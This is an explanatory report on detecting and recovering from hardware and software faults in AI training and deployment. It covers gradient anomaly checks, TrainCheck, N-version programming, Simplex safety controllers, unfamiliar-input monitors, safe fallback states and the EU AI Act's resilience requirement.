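TrainSDC missed more than half of the smaller forward-pass faults, yet training ended almost exactly where it would have without faults. The missed faults seem to have done little lasting harm, and scaling the gradients prevented most of the remaining harm. With ten corrupted numbers, scaling alone reduced the rise in loss to 0.0003 for Llama and 0.0011 for Qwen. With 100,000, the gradients became infinite when scaling was the only protection.

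The software caught every error injected directly into queries and keys. The largest group of errors it missed was in the attention scores and weights, which the model calculates from the queries and keys. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps.

These results apply to one-off faults, because the researchers stopped injecting faults whenever the software repeated a step. A GPU with a lasting defect might fail again when the step is repeated. The tests also used only six GPUs and fairly small models.

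### Repeating a suspect training step

Altenbernd and colleagues use a cheaper check that looks only at the end of each training step, when the optimizer has worked out how to change the weights. They divide the weights into groups, measure the typical size of the update in each group, and call the largest result R. The software raises an alarm if

|R(now) − R(previous step)| > μ / (α √ΔG),

where μ is the average change in R early in training, ΔG is how much the overall gradient has grown since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. The researchers chose α = 0.05. If the gradient has grown by 1, R has to change by 20 times its usual amount to trigger an alarm. If the gradient has grown by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. An infinite or undefined gradient always triggers one.

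After an alarm, the software repeats the step with the same text. If R jumps by the same amount again, the cause may be an unusual batch of text rather than a faulty chip. If the jump disappears, the repeat has probably replaced a bad update with a good one.

The researchers trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights for 10,000 steps, injecting a fault about once every 100 steps. The faults raised the final loss by 0.08 to 0.12. When the software repeated suspect steps, the final loss matched that of fault-free training at all three sizes. The check slowed training by roughly 1% and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs. Correcting a fault meant repeating one step, while each uncorrected fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. But here too, the researchers switched the faults off during the repeat.

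Xia and colleagues got worse results when they tested this method against their own. It added 11% to 12% to the running time and undid less than half of the damage from ten corrupted numbers. It did better with 100,000 corrupted numbers, presumably because bigger errors disturb the updates more visibly. The running times may differ because the two groups implemented the check differently and their models processed different amounts of text between updates.

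If repeating the computation produces the error again, the software needs another way to recover. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish *rollback*, which returns the system to an earlier saved state, from *rollforward*, which moves it to a new state without the error. They suggest trying rollback first and rollforward if the error persists, since an error that keeps returning probably has a lasting cause. In a training cluster, rollforward could mean leaving out the suspect GPU's gradient and continuing with those from the other GPUs. Engineers can then replace the suspect GPU.

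Even rare false alarms become frequent in a large cluster. If each of 16,000 GPUs has a one in a million chance of a false alarm at each step, the cluster will repeat about one step in 60 unnecessarily. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that the software can avoid this by checking once, after the GPUs have combined their gradients, but a check at that point cannot identify which GPU was at fault.

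Rollback works for training because the software can restore everything the error changed. But an AI agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer, so the system has to limit the harm before such an action takes effect. In the double refund described earlier, the agent's software could give each refund a unique number, and the payment service could refuse to pay a refund with the same number twice. A limit on how much the agent may refund in an hour would also reduce the losses from faults that nobody has thought of.

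### Mistakes in the training program

Repeating a step doesn't help if the program itself is wrong. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes such a fault in the 2022 training of BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. The training ran on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The software divided most layers among several GPUs but gave each GPU its own copy of the small normalization layers. These copies should have stayed identical. Because of a bug in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, the software clipped the gradients for these layers on only one GPU, so the copies slowly diverged.

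The loss looked normal throughout. The developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating a different error, and needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

A check for identical copies would have caught the bug almost immediately, but someone would have had to think of it. TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, generates such checks automatically. It records what several healthy training programs do as they run and looks for rules that always hold, such as "these weights are the same on every GPU". It also identifies when each rule applies, since most weights in a divided model are supposed to differ between GPUs. It then checks the rules while a new program trains. In a small reproduction of the BLOOM fault, the bug took effect in the second step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

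The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Tools that checked for odd patterns in the loss, accuracy and gradient size detected only two. One of the errors TrainCheck missed made training stop too early, which it couldn't detect because it doesn't track ordinary variables such as a step count. The other left some weights out of a saved checkpoint. With five or six healthy programs to learn from, TrainCheck had a false positive rate below 2%.

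TrainCheck can only learn rules about features that its example programs use. One of the 20 errors involved a mixture-of-experts model, and only one of the 15 DeepSpeed tutorials trains such a model. If TrainCheck learned from only the other 14, it would have no rule for mixture-of-experts models.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at the causes of 88 silent training errors. The user's own code caused 32%, the training framework another 32%, and hardware 12%. Most of the cases came from public bug reports, which may undercount hardware errors because users blame them on software. Still, a company that protects only against faulty chips will probably leave many silent errors undetected.

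### When two versions fail together

Another way to catch software faults is to have two teams write the same program separately and compare the outputs. If each version fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

Now suppose a tenth of each version's failures come from a cause that affects both. These shared failures alone occur at a rate of

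0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 uses. The pair now fails together about 100 times as often, although each version is as reliable as before.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption in 1984. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it, and they then ran all 27 on a million new tests. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

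In 1,255 of the tests, however, two or more versions failed on the same input. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight versions failed.

The shared mistakes tended to be subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmers' university made no obvious difference, and the shared faults the researchers had analysed affected programs from both universities.

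Using two versions still cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 50. According to the published counts, the average version failed in about 702 of the million tests, while two versions picked at random failed together in about 13. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one in a million tests, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of a second version.

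Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one problem and that the programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates the most critical systems need.

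Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Language models now write programs cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions. If one model writes all of them, the versions may contain the same mistakes, just as the students' programs shared errors in geometry.

A company could also ask several language models the same question and compare their answers. Different models probably share some weaknesses too, because their developers train them on much of the same text. In Wan and Wang's tests of image models, the combinations of blur and typing errors on which three models failed most often predicted well where the fourth would fail. The models may also run on the same serving software and share its bugs.

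### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

A backup can do less than the main system. In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a much simpler one takes over when the complex one is about to do something dangerous. The simple controller may be slow and clumsy, but it is small enough for engineers to test and analyse thoroughly.

Take a delivery robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs

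2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

to stop. If the safety controller checks the distance ahead every 0.2 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.4 metres before braking begins. The controller therefore brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 2.4 metres away, whatever the AI planner wants to do. The planner can contain any number of bugs without driving the robot into a wall, as long as the distance sensor and the brakes work.

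The safety controller has to take over while it can still prevent the accident. If it waited until an obstacle was 1 metre away, it would act too late, even if its logic were correct. It also needs its own source of information, because if it got its list of obstacles from the AI's vision software, it would miss the same obstacles as the planner.

No rule as simple as one about distance can check whether an AI system has read a medical scan correctly, so engineers sometimes use a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs. For example, the monitor may measure how much the model's internal numbers for a scan differ from those for its training examples, and hand the case to a person if the difference is too large.

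Such monitors miss some unfamiliar inputs and flag some familiar ones, and these false alarms are especially troublesome when triggers are rare. Suppose one scan in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar scans and 2% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 scans, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 1,998. Staff who see 21 false alarms for every real one may stop taking the alarms seriously. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar scans through. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice when they delayed their test car's emergency braking.

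A system can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly or get a familiar one wrong. Chat models cope fairly well with text split into tokens in ways they have never seen. A monitor for unfamiliar scenes would probably not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because a school bus is a common sight and the fault was in the rules for what to do after detecting one.

### When stopping makes things worse

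When a system detects an error it can't correct, it needs to enter a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that each used a pair of programs. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed, because a stopped train is usually safe. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the computers that controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. The aircraft couldn't stop in flight, but the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without that system.

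Many AI systems have no state that is always safe. A car that stops in a quiet street is a nuisance, but in a motorway tunnel it may cause a crash. After a collision in San Francisco, Cruise's car carried out its fallback of pulling over while a pedestrian was underneath it, and this caused further harm. An AI agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer may have taken money from one account without adding it to the other. Designers therefore need to choose a fallback for each situation, and the system has to recognise which situation it is in, even though an error has just occurred.

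A fallback can also fail because it receives too many requests at once. Suppose a hospital's AI system reads 1,000 scans a day. A monitor flags 2% of them as unfamiliar and sends those to radiologists, who have time for 100 extra scans a day. One night, a software update makes the scanner's images slightly darker. The next day the monitor flags 600 scans, and the radiologists fall 500 behind. Waymo's remote staff had the same problem during the San Francisco power cut.

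Computers can overload each other in the same way. If two data centres each run at 70% of their capacity and one fails, the other receives 140% of what it can handle and may fail too. Two centres can back each other up only if neither normally exceeds 50%. With *n* equal centres, each has to stay below

(n − 1) / n

of its capacity for the group to survive the loss of one, which is 80% for five centres. The spare capacity costs money and looks wasteful on every ordinary day.

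Engineers can reduce the risk by giving each system a fallback that needs no outside help. The hospital could send the most urgent scans to the radiologists first. A company that serves a model could switch to a smaller one during an overload and reject some requests immediately, so that users don't all wait for answers that arrive too late. The company would have to test this fallback on its whole service, because a trial on 1% of the traffic won't create an overload.

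### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. These may arise inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly through interactions with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this resilience. They may use redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not specifically require such plans.

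The article doesn't give a maximum failure rate or say which faults a system has to survive. A backup model that uses the same serving software as the main model would count as redundancy in the ordinary sense, but both might fail at the same time.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment. The later one is for AI built into products that already come under EU safety rules.

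### Which faults each check misses

Comparing two runs reveals a fault only if the fault affects them differently. The table shows whether a second run would expose each of five kinds of fault, depending on what the engineers change between runs.

| Fault | Nothing changed | Another chip | Another chip and other serving software | Another chip, other software and another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
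| One-off bit flip in a calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting defect in a chip | Only if its errors vary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bug in the serving software | Only if it depends on load or timing | Only if it depends on load, timing or the chip | Usually | Usually |
| Badly trained token | No | No | No | Usually |
| First message missing from a stored conversation | No | No | No | No |

Changing more between two runs exposes more faults, but it also makes fault-free runs more likely to give different results. A system can require results to match to the last bit when both runs use the same chip, but it has to allow for rounding differences when the second run uses other serving software. Two different models will often word a correct answer differently, so a simple comparison between them works only for short answers, such as a number or a choice from a list.

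Error handlers can have faults too, and Avižienis and colleagues say that they need their own protection. For instance, gradient clipping can throw away good gradients along with a bad one. A backup that runs only in emergencies can contain a latent fault for years, so engineers have to run the backup on purpose now and then.

The last row of the table is the cooking assistant from the beginning of the report. It could ask three different models for a dessert and get almond cake from all of them, because none of them received the message about the nut allergy. Every number inside the models would be in its normal range, and a request for a dessert is familiar. A much simpler check would catch the fault by counting the messages before a conversation goes into storage and again when it comes back. TrainCheck found a similar fault in the code that prepared images for a model called Pixtral.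 The code kept only the first item of each batch, and TrainCheck detected that fewer items came out than had gone in.
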